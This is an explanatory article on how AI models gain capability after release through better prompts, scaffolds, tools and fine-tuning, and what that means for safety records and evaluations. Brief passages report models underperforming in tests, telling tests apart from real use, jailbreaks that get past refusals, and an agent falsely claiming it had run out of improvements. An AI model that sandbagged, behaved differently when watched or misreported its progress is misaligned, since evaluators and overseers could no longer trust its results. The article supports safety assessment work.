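# Capability Gains After Release and What They Mean for AI Safety Records

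## What a safety record covers and what can change after release

Capability gains after release are improvements in what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do that appear once the public has the model, without anyone training a new one. Users find better ways to word their requests. Programmers connect the model to other software or let it work on one task for hours, and some train it a little further on their own examples. A language model, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, may therefore solve problems in its second year that it could not solve in its first.

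Capability gains after release matter for AI safety because much of the trust in a released model rests on its safety record, meaning the tests it has passed and the time people have used it without serious harm. If people mostly used only part of what the model could do while that record built up, a clean record may reflect how they used it rather than a limit on what it can do.

### One model in two settings

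A model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, which set how strongly the parts of its network act on one another. Training adjusts the weights, and after release they stay the same unless someone trains the model again. People usually use a model as part of a larger system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey written with guidance from over 100 experts, separates the model from the system around it. In its example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat interface, content processing and web access.

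An invented example shows how much a model's surroundings can matter. An employee at a haulage firm pastes a file of 3,000 deliveries into a chat window and asks which month had the most late ones. The file and the question together are the prompt. The model has to answer in one go, miscounts, and names March.

The next day the employee gives the same file and question to the same model, with unchanged weights, through a program that can run code. The model writes a short script, which crashes because half the dates put the day before the month. The program feeds the error message back to the model, which writes a corrected script that returns the right answer, November. The code runner is a tool. The program that offers the tool, keeps the earlier steps in the model's input and prompts the model again after a failure is a scaffold, which many developers call a harness.

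A better prompt might have been enough, such as one with an instruction to check the date format before counting. The firm could also have collected a few hundred solved files and fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on them. Fine-tuning does change the weights, but it starts from the released ones and costs very little compared with the original training. Developers do a great deal of this further training before release, which they call post-training, to make a raw model follow instructions and reason.

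Elicitation is getting a model to show what it can do, by any of these methods. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's observed performance and the best it could reach with better elicitation. Nobody observes that best performance directly, so every figure for the gap is an estimate, and usually too low.

The writer Gwern (2020) said of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year, that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." In the overwhelming majority of cases where GPT-3 had seemed to fail, Gwern eventually found a prompt and settings that worked. This is one user's experience, reported without a count, but the asymmetry holds generally, because a poor prompt can make a model fail even when it has the knowledge.

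### Incidents and test results

A safety record has two parts. The incident record covers harm that people have seen while a system was in use. The evaluation record contains the results of tests that developers and outside testers run before or after release.

Incident records and tests both have weaknesses unrelated to later capability gains. Bengio and colleagues find that systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI-related harm remain limited for most risks, so a short list of incidents may partly reflect poor reporting. Tests can err in either direction. High benchmark scores often overstate practical usefulness because the tests leave out the complications of real work. Some models have performed below their ability in experimental tests, and it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from ordinary use. Weak elicitation also makes scores too low, for example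 when a tester gives a model only a chat window for a task that requires running code.

The evaluation record and the incident record also cover different conditions. A testing team may build a stronger scaffold than any ordinary user has, so the evaluation record may cover conditions that the incident record does not. Millions of users will also try things no testing team thought of.

To judge what a test result shows about a model, readers need to know how the testers got it. According to Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, a capability claim that leaves out how the testers elicited the model's performance applies only to the configuration they tested. They audited 18,574 academic papers that evaluate language models. Among full-text articles on reasoning models, which can work through intermediate steps before answering, only 21.2% disclosed whether the testers had switched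 reasoning on. Only 18.4% of full-text papers gave the date of the evaluation, and about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. When a paper reports that AI cannot do something, readers will therefore often be unable to find out what the testers tried. The audited papers mostly study applied fields such as medicine, law and education, and developers may document their safety tests better.

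### The argument

The case against relying on a past record runs as follows.

1. People built up the model's safety record under certain conditions of use: certain prompts, tools, scaffolds and amounts of computing.
2. Later, somebody found better conditions, under which the model does more.
3. The additional capability was already within reach of the same weights while the record was building up.
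4. Therefore the record did not test that capability, and the absence of harm in it is no evidence that the capability was absent.

Few people would dispute that a safety record comes from particular conditions. Whether better conditions are found later, and how much they add to a model's capabilities, are empirical questions whose answers vary by task and model. The main philosophical question is what "within reach of the same weights" means.

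*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) identifies a language model with its architecture and weights alone, and treats prompts, scaffolds and filters as background conditions. Poor conditions can make a capable model fail, just as poor light can make an expert miss a forged vase. The paper defines a model as able to do a task if there is at least one set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as an attempt at that task. To establish that a model lacks an ability, a tester would therefore have to rule out every set of conditions. No finite programme of tests can do this, though a thorough one can make inability likely.

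The definition also excludes results that the model did not produce by doing the task itself. If a user tells a model to answer "57" to everything and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the model has not added the numbers when it answers "57". The same applies to scaffolds. If the haulage firm's program had already contained a finished script for counting late deliveries, the November result would have been due to the script rather than the model.

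*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines capability differently. It requires a model's average score across a range of questions and prompts to stay well above a baseline, even when the wording changes slightly. A model that solves a task reliably with one prompt in a hundred, and never with the other ninety-nine, may well lack the capability by this definition but has it by Harding and Sharadin's. The average is a sensible measure of everyday usefulness, but a safety record has to hold up even when someone finds the one prompt that works and shares it, so Harding and Sharadin's definition fits better there. They also acknowledge that for some harmful outputs a single success may already be a concern.

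When a scaffold becomes very elaborate, chaining many model calls together, Harding and Sharadin think it appropriate to regard the whole as a new model, even if the underlying weights are unchanged, though they call the choice of boundary largely conventional. The choice matters less for safety than it might seem to, because the public has access to the components either way, but it does affect whether we say that the old model could do the task or that somebody built something new out of it.

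Fine-tuning is the other hard case. *The Master Key Hypothesis* distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which a model acquires only through explicit training. By that standard, some of the capabilities that fine-tuning adds were not in the released weights. Anyone with those weights and a modest set of examples could still have added them, and this kind of access is what matters for a release decision.

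A safety record does not show how a model will behave once new methods make it more capable, but this gap does not mean the model is dangerous. The record remains useful for the conditions it covered, though how much statistical weight a long clean record keeps is a separate question. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains that a hired team of testers can stand in for likely attackers if the team has at least as much labour and skill and the conditions of use stay fixed. No developer can assemble a stand-in for the entire machine-learning research community, whose scaffolds and training methods keep improving. While a model runs only on its developer's own servers, the developer can repeat the tests as methods advance and act on the results. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its weights, the developer can still repeat the tests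 but cannot undo the release.

### Why a harm may not have occurred

Suppose that in two years nobody has used a certain model to break into a company's network. The model may be unable to do it. People tend to infer this from a clean record, and the best evidence for it is a serious attempt that failed, made by skilled people with good tools, plenty of computing power and perhaps fine-tuning. If the model is unable to do it, better prompts will not make the break-in possible, but further training or a new model might.

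The model may also have the ability without anyone having drawn it out. From outside, this looks exactly like inability, since in both cases people try and fail, or do not think of trying. But at any time, someone could publish a better scaffold that draws the ability out. The argument in the numbered premises is about this situation.

A model may also have a clean safety record despite a known or suspected dangerous ability, because something else prevents the harm. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. If no such attack follows, the reason may be that the safeguards worked, that very few people want to carry one out, or that the models could not have helped enough. A jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets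 a model past its refusals, or a new user with worse intentions could then lead to harm even if the model is no more capable than before.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A developer who learns of a jailbreak can repair a filter, but if a new scaffold doubles the model's performance on hacking tasks, the developer has to reassess what the model can do, a question the original tests had seemed to answer.

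### Where later gains come from

In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI use the term "non-model gains" for improvements that do not come from the first large training run or from standard post-training. They classify these gains by what somebody adds to the model.

| Type of gain | What somebody adds | Example in Goemans and colleagues | Who can obtain it |
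|---|---|---|---|
| Inference gain | More computing while the model works on a task | A small Qwen model matched larger reasoning models such as o3-mini through a new method of spending more computing per answer | Anyone who can pay for the computing |
| Systems gain | Scaffolds, tools, elaborate prompts, fine-tuning for a narrow use | Big Sleep, a Google system with a code browser and debugger, found a previously unknown software flaw | Anyone with the skill, or with a copy of the recipe |
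| Asset gain | Restricted data, expertise or hardware | Classified data, such as undisclosed software vulnerabilities | The few organisations that hold the asset |

In practice, these types of gain occur together. For example, an agent that searches for software flaws uses a scaffold to recognise them and extra computing to try many attacks. Asset gains are the hardest to assess because a developer cannot test its model with secret data it does not have, and outsiders cannot easily learn how much the data added.

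The paper links these gains to three ways in which oversight focused on the model can fail. In an elicitation failure, the developer does not discover what the model can do when others use it. In a mitigation failure, the developer knows of a dangerous ability but cannot contain it. The third problem, "overhang cost", is an increase in the expected harm from each capability that the tests missed. As models improve, a gap of the same size in testing can lead to more harm.

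Goemans and colleagues also address the objection that the underlying model still limits what any scaffold or extra computing can achieve. They concede that many of the most impressive demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. But they argue that more people can reach a dangerous level as cheap enhancements spread, even if the highest level anyone reaches still depends on the best model. This argument seems right, if incomplete, and it supports their case for adding other forms of governance to model testing. It also implies that gains after release are least worrying when the underlying model is weak.

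They expect further gains from sources including robot bodies, the combined effects of many AI systems in wide use, and continual learning, in which a model's weights keep changing during use. Continual learning would undermine the argument most, because there would be no fixed set of weights for a safety record to describe.

### When a gain counts as post-release

Reports of improvement often combine changes that have very different implications for a safety record. A gain counts fully as post-release only if the same weights were already public when someone found it. Weights count as public if anyone can download them or if people can use the model through a company's service. Fine-tuning by outsiders qualifies if they started from public weights.

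Comparing two scaffolds on the same day does not meet this standard. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), for example, set out to test whether changing only the scaffold would move at least one model's score by ten percentage points or more on the first level of GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. It cites earlier scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, of 33% with low elicitation and 62.2% with high. Such differences show how much scores depend on elicitation, and so how badly a weak test can mislead. Without dates, they don't show whether the better scaffold was already available when the model was released.

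A new model released later has different weights, which have no safety record yet, and its better scores are not evidence of what the older weights could do. With hosted models, a change in weights is easy to miss because a developer may keep fine-tuning a model after release without changing the product's name.

In an early experiment, METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, ran several versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks in programming, research and reasoning. With the same simple scaffold, the success rate rose from 5% for the raw model to 30% for OpenAI's June 2023 version. That gain fails the test because it came from OpenAI's post-training, which changed the weights. METR then kept the June 2023 version fixed and added better prompts, more tools, and a scoring model that picked the best of eight possible actions at each step. Success rose from 30% to 38%,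 but the difference was not statistically significant. METR left out GPT-4 Turbo, a later release, because it was probably built on a different base model, which would have made the comparison less clear.

Only the eight points could be a post-release gain, and they may be noise. The low figure also does not establish how much GPT-4 could have improved, because METR had only limited means of fine-tuning the model, left many obvious techniques untried, and expected that substantial room for improvement remained.

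## How the size of a later gain is measured

The eight percentage points that METR added to GPT-4's success rate could be a large improvement or a small one. A test score is the share of questions a model gets right, so it depends on how hard the test's builders made them. If many questions are just beyond the model's ability, a slight improvement may add thirty points. If the model can already answer all the easy questions and the rest are far too hard, even a substantial improvement may add nothing.

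In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) compares benchmarks with school exams. A pupil who gets 6 out of 10 is probably better at maths than one who gets 4, but that doesn't make the first 50% better. Benchmark scores likewise rank models without measuring how far apart they are, so ten points on a coding test may reflect a much larger or smaller difference in ability than ten points on a biology test.

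The research group Epoch AI tries to get around this by fitting one S-shaped curve to the results of many models on many benchmarks. In its Capabilities Index, a model's expected score on a benchmark is σ(α(A − D)), where A is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. With α at 1, a model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%. One unit more ability raises that to 73%, and a second unit raises it to 88%, so the first unit adds 23 points and the second adds 15. Lewis objects that the choice of curve fixes these intervals, that other curves can fit the data just as well, and that different benchmarks may not follow the same curve.

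### The compute-equivalent gain

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) use training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, as the common unit. More training compute improves performance on most tests, so the gain from a better prompt or a new tool can be expressed as how much more training compute would produce the same improvement. They call this the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) and define it in four steps.

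1. Take a model trained with compute C and measure its performance p without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same compute C, this time with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide the second amount of compute by the first: CEG = C′/C.

The definition assumes that developers choose the best balance between model size and the amount of training text. Otherwise C is not the least compute that would give performance p, and the ratio is wrong.

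A case from the survey shows the calculation. A language model wrote many solutions to each maths problem, and a second model, called a verifier, picked the one it rated highest. When the verifier had learned only from whether final answers were right, the pair solved 52% of the problems. Researchers then trained the verifier on human judgements of every step in a solution, which raised the success rate by about eight points, to roughly 60%. A larger model with 200 times the training compute reached 72% with the original kind of verifier. If scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, multiplying compute by 200 adds 20 points, so adding eight points takes a factor of 200^(8/20), or about 8. So C′ is about 8C and the CEG is about 8.

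An enhancement's CEG depends heavily on how much the task benefits from extra training. If each tenfold increase in compute adds s points to the score, an enhancement that adds g points has a CEG of 10^(g/s). An eight-point gain therefore has a CEG of 2.5 on a test where tenfold compute adds 20 points, but 10,000 on a test where it adds only two. A very high CEG may mean only that extra training does little for that task. By this method, Minerva, a version of Google's PaLM model fine-tuned on carefully cleaned scientific text, has a CEG of 5 on a set of school-level word problems and 1,700 on a harder maths benchmark. When Minerva also generates many answers and submits the most common one, its CEG on the harder benchmark rises to 1.2 million. Davidson and colleagues regard some of these estimates as implausibly high.

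Often there are too few results to fit a line, so researchers can only estimate a lower bound on the CEG. On the word problems, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters (the individual weights) improved more from step-by-step reasoning than from being scaled up to 540 billion. Google had trained both sizes on the same amount of text, so the larger one used about nine times the compute. The CEG of step-by-step reasoning is therefore at least about 9.

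### The 2023 survey

Davidson and colleagues applied this method to published results, mostly for models of the GPT-3 and PaLM generation. Their December 2023 survey divides enhancements into five kinds. The table gives one example of each.

| Kind | Example | CEG | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Computing per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Above 20 on factual, maths and date questions | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
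| Prompting | Chain of thought, in which the prompt leads the model to reason step by step | Above 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that tries several courses of action and reflects on its failures | Above 10 on HumanEval, a coding test | None | About 80 times |
| Solution choice | A verifier that rates 100 candidate answers | Above 26 on a maths benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |
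| Data | Fine-tuning on coding puzzles that the model wrote and solved, after a program had checked the solutions | Above 22 on a coding benchmark | About 0.04% | Unchanged |

Most of the enhancements had a CEG above 5, and many were above 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. Running the enhanced model sometimes took no more compute than before and sometimes about 100 times as much, or 200 times for the step-by-step verifier. These figures leave out human labour, which can be considerable. The verifier needed 800,000 human judgements, which would take more than 1,000 hours at five seconds each.

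The survey's main result soon reached policymakers. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an earlier edition of the expert survey by Bengio and colleagues, summarised it as a gain equal to about five times more training resources for less than 1% of the cost. This summarises the typical figures fairly but omits that each figure applies only to particular tests. More training usually helps with many tasks, whereas Toolformer gained a factor of over 20 in maths and nothing significant in translation, even though it had a translation tool.

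The survey uses "post-training" to also mean after the first large training run, even though this may be well before release. One of its larger figures, a CEG above 3,900, is for InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 to follow instructions. A chat model released today has already had such training, so its safety record starts with that gain included, and the same gain cannot come as a surprise later.

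Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and have little confidence in any single estimate. Many of their figures are lower bounds, which suggests the true gains are larger. But other features of the method push the figures up. The inventors of a technique may report the benchmarks on which it does best, and when several comparisons were possible on one benchmark, Davidson and colleagues usually kept the highest figure.

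The chain-of-thought estimate shows how much this can matter. Google had trained its largest PaLM model on too little text for its size, which made extra compute look less useful than it was. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with a newer family of models, the CEG on seven of eight benchmarks fell to between 1.2 and 2. The eighth gave no meaningful result because, without chain of thought, the larger model did worse than the smaller one.

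The figure for LATS has a different weakness. It is based on GPT-3.5 with LATS scoring 86.9% on HumanEval and beating a plainly prompted GPT-4. But in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Lifland, Becker and Campos collected scores from four papers for GPT-4 without a scaffold, and these ranged from 67% to 87%. Compared with the highest of these scores, GPT-3.5 with LATS shows no gain over GPT-4.

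The CEG is undefined for some enhancements. For example, a model without internet access can't place an order on a website however much it is trained, so there is no C′ to estimate. This is true of many of the agent scaffolds that matter most for safety.

The survey also did not settle how gains combine. Davidson and colleagues suspect diminishing returns when several enhancements are applied to the same task, since multiplying their separate figures would quickly give absurd totals. It is also unclear whether gains grow with model size. Chain of thought usually helped larger models more, but Lifland and colleagues note that OpenAI has reported less benefit from fine-tuning GPT-4 than GPT-3.5.

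Controlled experiments would remove some of this uncertainty. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports an experiment in which researchers trained small versions of GPT-2 with and without certain design changes and calculated the CEG from how well each version predicted text. The paper distinguishes changes that help at every scale from those whose benefit depends on the amount of compute. But the experiment tested only changes that developers make when building a model, so it did not test what users can add later.

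### METR's controlled experiment

METR's March 2024 experiment is closer to the situation after release. METR used the same tasks throughout and did not use them while developing its agents. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per task, by which point more tokens no longer helped.

OpenAI's training produced about 26 of the 34 points of improvement between the raw model and METR's best agent, but part of that gain came before GPT-4's public release. METR's series runs from the raw model to the first public version of March 2023 (0314) and then to the June 2023 version (0613). Only the step from 0314 to 0613 happened after release, and it involved new weights. The 26-point total combines both steps without separating them. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) provides other evidence that some of the gain came before release. The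 launch version, which OpenAI had fine-tuned further, completed a few more agent tasks than a pre-release GPT-4.

The starting figure of 5% is probably also too low. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model and thinks better results were possible. A higher starting figure would shrink the gain from OpenAI's training.

The same kind of training made almost no difference to average scores on exam questions. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the raw model averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, and the model trained on human feedback averaged 74.0%. Some scores rose, such as chemistry olympiad questions (51.7% to 63.3%), and others fell, such as SAT maths (91.4% to 86.2%). This is probably because multiple-choice questions mainly test knowledge the raw model already has, while an agent must also follow instructions, use tools in the right format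 and keep going over many steps. The size of the gain therefore depends on the task, even for one model and one kind of training.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The survey suggests that cheap enhancements bring large gains, while METR worked hard on its agents for an eight-point improvement that may be noise. Much of the difference comes from their baselines. The survey measured several of its enhancements against raw models or models with plain prompts, while METR started with a model that OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions and use tools. METR tentatively concluded that it is not easy to make a model much more capable once a developer has competently fine-tuned it as an agent.

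METR's tasks also ruled out some of the most successful methods, including LATS and a similar agent called Reflexion, because these rely on submitting several answers and getting feedback on each. METR did run two open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of the ReAct agent, and both performed noticeably worse than its own simple one. A scaffold that does well in the paper that introduces it may therefore help little in other settings.

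The two results look closer when expressed in the same unit. METR found that, with its best scaffold, the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 was comparable to the gain from OpenAI's training, so perhaps 26 points. Davidson and colleagues put GPT-4's training compute at about ten times that of GPT-3.5, based on outside estimates. If ten times the compute adds 26 points, METR's eight points correspond to a CEG of 10^(8/26), or about 2. The conversion is very rough because the two models differ in more than compute and the eight points are uncertain. A CEG of 2 is still well below the survey's typical figure of 5, but it matches the revised estimates for chain of thought.

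METR's starting point is more realistic for a chat model already on the market, and I expect a single new prompt or scaffold to add less than the survey's headline figures suggest. However, METR left many techniques untried, and it did not choose its tasks to represent dangerous capabilities. Developers may have done less work on those capabilities, leaving more room for improvement.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

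The clearest later estimate concerns reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published in August 2025, fitted a curve to the training compute and test scores of OpenAI's GPT models, then used it to estimate how much training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much. Across three benchmarks and several pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10.

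Pairing the models involves some guesswork because companies rarely disclose which older model a new one builds on. For Anthropic's Claude models, Epoch AI assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra reasoning training. On that assumption, the training and the longer thinking during use contributed about equally to the gains. The gains were broader than those from many older enhancements. Only about 10% of the benchmarks that Epoch AI checked showed essentially no improvement, though most benchmarks use questions with clear answers, on which reasoning models do best.

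In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published related evidence in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The article discusses pretraining loss, a measure of how poorly a raw model predicts text. This measure does not reflect the effects of the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese news report on the article, lists GPT-4o and o1 with the same loss of about 0.904 but scores of 127 and 142.5 on a capability index. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss of about 0.876 and scored 137. By this index, reinforcement learning produced a larger gain over GPT-4o than a considerably better raw model did.

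Both comparisons show that training after the first large run can still produce large gains. Neither strictly measures a gain after release, because o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were new models with new weights. The comparisons are most relevant to open-weight models, whose users can attempt similar training.

### Forecasting later gains

In March 2024, Lifland and colleagues tried to forecast how much a model released in one year will gain from enhancements that people develop in later years, which is what a safety assessor most needs to know. They had in mind models that outsiders could keep improving because the weights were open, stolen or leaked. They counted only enhancements that cost at most 10% as much as the original training and made each use at most about 100 times more expensive.

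First they lowered the published figures to represent an average task. For example, they gave web browsing a CEG of 20 for answering questions, but only 8 overall. Then they allowed for overlap by raising each additional gain to a power below 1. Toolformer has a CEG of 7 but overlaps with earlier tools, so they gave it a power of 0.3. This multiplied the running total for tools by 7^0.3, or about 1.8, raising the total from 9 to 16.

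They combined the five kinds of enhancement by counting the largest total in full, raising the second largest to the power 0.6, the third to the power 0.6², and so on. The resulting trend was a tenfold increase in total CEG per year. Replacing 0.6 with values between 0.3 and 0.8 gave yearly increases from about fourfold to fortyfold.

These numbers rest largely on judgement, as Lifland and colleagues stress. Applying their formula to their totals for late 2023 gives a combined CEG of about 45,000 over a raw model with a plain prompt, which is hard to believe for an average task. They point out that no enhancement is likely to make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming, so the gains available from any one model must have a limit. Part of the trend also reflects growing spending on each answer, and the data come from different models, which hides diminishing returns on any single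 one.

The forecast is therefore weak evidence for a tenfold yearly gain, and even weaker evidence that such a gain would continue for several years. Lifland and colleagues came to doubt the CEG as a measure over long periods and tentatively recommended tracking raw performance instead. They proposed testing many combinations of published enhancements on a fixed set of models, using benchmarks relevant to dangerous capabilities.

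## Prompts, tools and agent scaffolds

The easiest way to get more out of a released model is to word the request better. In the best-known example, from *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) added "Let's think step by step" to questions for text-davinci-002, a model that OpenAI already offered to outside programmers. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step school math word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set.

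### Step-by-step prompting

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on the text so far. Suppose a bakery fills three trays with 12 rolls each and sells 17 of the rolls. A model that must immediately state how many are left has to calculate 19 without writing down any steps. If it first writes that 3 times 12 is 36, it can use that figure and only has to subtract 17. After the model had written out its reasoning, Kojima and colleagues sent that reasoning back to it with a second prompt asking for the final answer.

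This was a real gain after release, because the weights stayed the same and anyone with access to the model could type the sentence. An earlier method scored higher by putting eight worked examples in the prompt, reaching 93.0% on MultiArith and 48.7% on GSM8K.

The added sentence did not help on every test. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy rose from 12.7% to 54.8%, but 12.7% is far worse than guessing, which suggests that the model was failing to answer in the expected form. When the request for the final answer was worded differently, the model scored 54.3% without the added sentence and 52.3% with it. *To CoT or not to CoT?*, a later analysis of more than 100 papers, found that step-by-step reasoning had strong benefits mainly in mathematics and logic.

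Developers have since trained models to reason in writing without being asked, so asking for it now adds little. By June 2025, *Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) had found that asking brought only marginal benefits for models built to reason and made them take 20% to 80% longer to answer. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the current flagship models of three leading developers reason by default and no longer let users switch reasoning off.

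Written reasoning still matters a great deal, even though telling the model to reason step by step adds little. Ariel and colleagues tested Qwen4-Max, a commercial Chinese model, on competition mathematics with its reasoning mode off. Step-by-step prompting added only 2.7 percentage points compared with asking for the final answer alone, but the model had answered at length on 79% of the questions when asked for only the answer. When the researchers wrote the opening of the answer themselves and stopped the model a few words later, leaving it no room to reason, step-by-step prompting scored 16.0 points higher than these restricted answers.

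A safety record from a current model therefore already includes most of this gain, but a tester can still remove it by accident. Ariel and colleagues gave 29 smaller open-weight models five example questions, with answers but no working, before the real question. This is a common way to demonstrate the right format. The models copied the short format and stopped showing their work. On GSM8K, the share of long answers fell from 43.7% to 4.0%, and average accuracy fell by 5.67 points.

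### One turn of an agent loop

A better prompt improves a single reply, while a scaffold lets the model act, look at the result and act again. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, illustrates well how the parts of this loop fit together, because the model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. It sees only a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of possible actions.

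Each turn, the scaffold builds a prompt from the instructions, the current grid, the possible actions and whatever it has kept from earlier turns. The model has no other record of those turns, so it has to rediscover anything the scaffold leaves out.

The model replies with an action, such as a click on one square, and the scaffold checks that the move is valid and carries it out. In other tasks the action may be a web search or a piece of code. Tools prevent failures that reasoning alone would not fix, such as those caused by a fact missing from the training data or a calculation over thousands of rows.

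The scaffold then returns the result of the action. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) describes a game in which each click changes a tile's colour, and small patterned tiles show which of their neighbours must match. A player who never saw the result of a click would have to guess this rule and play the whole level by that guess. With feedback, a wrong guess wastes a move or two. Programming agents benefit in the same way from error messages and failed tests.

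Next, the scaffold adds the action and its result to the model's memory. Long tasks produce more text than a model can take in at once, so the scaffold has to cut some of it. If it deletes the oldest turns, it may lose the ones in which the model worked out the rules. A summary can keep the rules and leave out the individual clicks.

The scaffold then prompts the model for its next action. In ReAct, the simplest common design, the model just acts, receives the result and repeats. Other scaffolds add a check to catch bad actions before they do damage. In METR's Triframe, one call to the model gives advice before every action, several more propose actions, and others rate the proposals. The scaffold carries out only the highest-rated one. NVIDIA's agent system AVO has a supervisor that looks for repeated, unproductive cycles and steers the main agent towards another approach.

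There is some evidence that such structure helps a model recover from mistakes. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* compared ReAct with a scaffold that divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and with another that writes a full plan before acting. On the harder questions, attempts that ran into a tool error still ended with a correct answer 38% of the time under ReAct, 57% with the rater and 51% with the full plan. However, the ReAct version had slightly different tools, so the structure may not explain the whole difference.

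A scaffold also affects when an agent stops working. In experiments from June 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had to find instructions for a poem-writing model that would please a hidden judge. It could use a fixed budget of judgements to check its progress. When the budget was large, the agent stopped with much of it left. Its score roughly doubled when the prompt explained that high scores were possible and the scaffold replaced the agent after each submitted answer with a fresh one, which received a summary and all the earlier results. Telling the same agent to work harder helped much less. In 13 of 15 such runs, it eventually claimed to have run out of improvements, and on average more than half the budget was still unused. The task rewarded persistence unusually directly, but many real projects also depend on not giving up early.

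### GPT-5.6 Sol and the missing memory

Memory made a large difference to the ARC-AGI-3 score of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model of summer 2026. Models earn credit for each level they complete, with later levels counting for more, and lose some of it if they need more moves than people did.

GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3 at first, which puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the trouble to the official scaffold. The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out each game again on every turn from its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also began deleting the oldest messages.

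OpenAI kept the model's private reasoning in its input (retained reasoning) and summarized old messages instead of deleting them (compaction). With these two settings changed, the model's score on the benchmark's 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%. The model's official score of 7.8% comes from a different set of games, so comparing it with 38.3% would exaggerate the gain.

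People outside OpenAI could already use the model by then. Selected partners had access from 26 June, the date of OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026). The general release was due on 9 July, according to Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026), and Notebookcheck later confirmed the release. OpenAI published its finding on 29 July, 20 days after the release.

But OpenAI was already using both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent, so ordinary users had a stronger version than the one the benchmark measured. The finding therefore casts doubt on a test result but mostly not on the incident record, which comes from use with the memory switched on. A developer could have found the problem before release by testing the model as customers would use it.

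The next improvement came from outside OpenAI. Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026) built *Tycho*, a scaffold that lets the model write a small Python program imitating the game it is playing. The model checks the program against a complete record of its earlier moves and uses it to test plans before making real moves. With Tycho, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 100% on the same 25 games. The model wrote each program itself while it played, so the solutions were not simply built into the scaffold.

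Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 also reached 100% with Tycho, and again in August with NVIDIA's AVO. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the model's official score on its release day in July as 30.2%. NVIDIA warns against attributing the difference to its scaffold, because the two runs used different reasoning settings and test conditions. The official test also uses games that outsiders cannot practise on. The same caveat applies to Tycho, because its developers chose among several versions by running them on all 25 public games.

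GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest example of a large scaffold gain after release, even allowing for some tuning. With the same weights, its score on the same games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% to 100% within weeks. The second increase is more worrying for a safety record because it relied on a scaffold that ordinary users did not have when the model came out.

### GPT-6 Astra on its first day

In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, tested OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, with two scaffolds. In the standard one, the model chooses which notes to carry forward from turn to turn. The other, called the provider adapter, keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations, much as OpenAI had done in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with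 the provider adapter, both on unpublished games.

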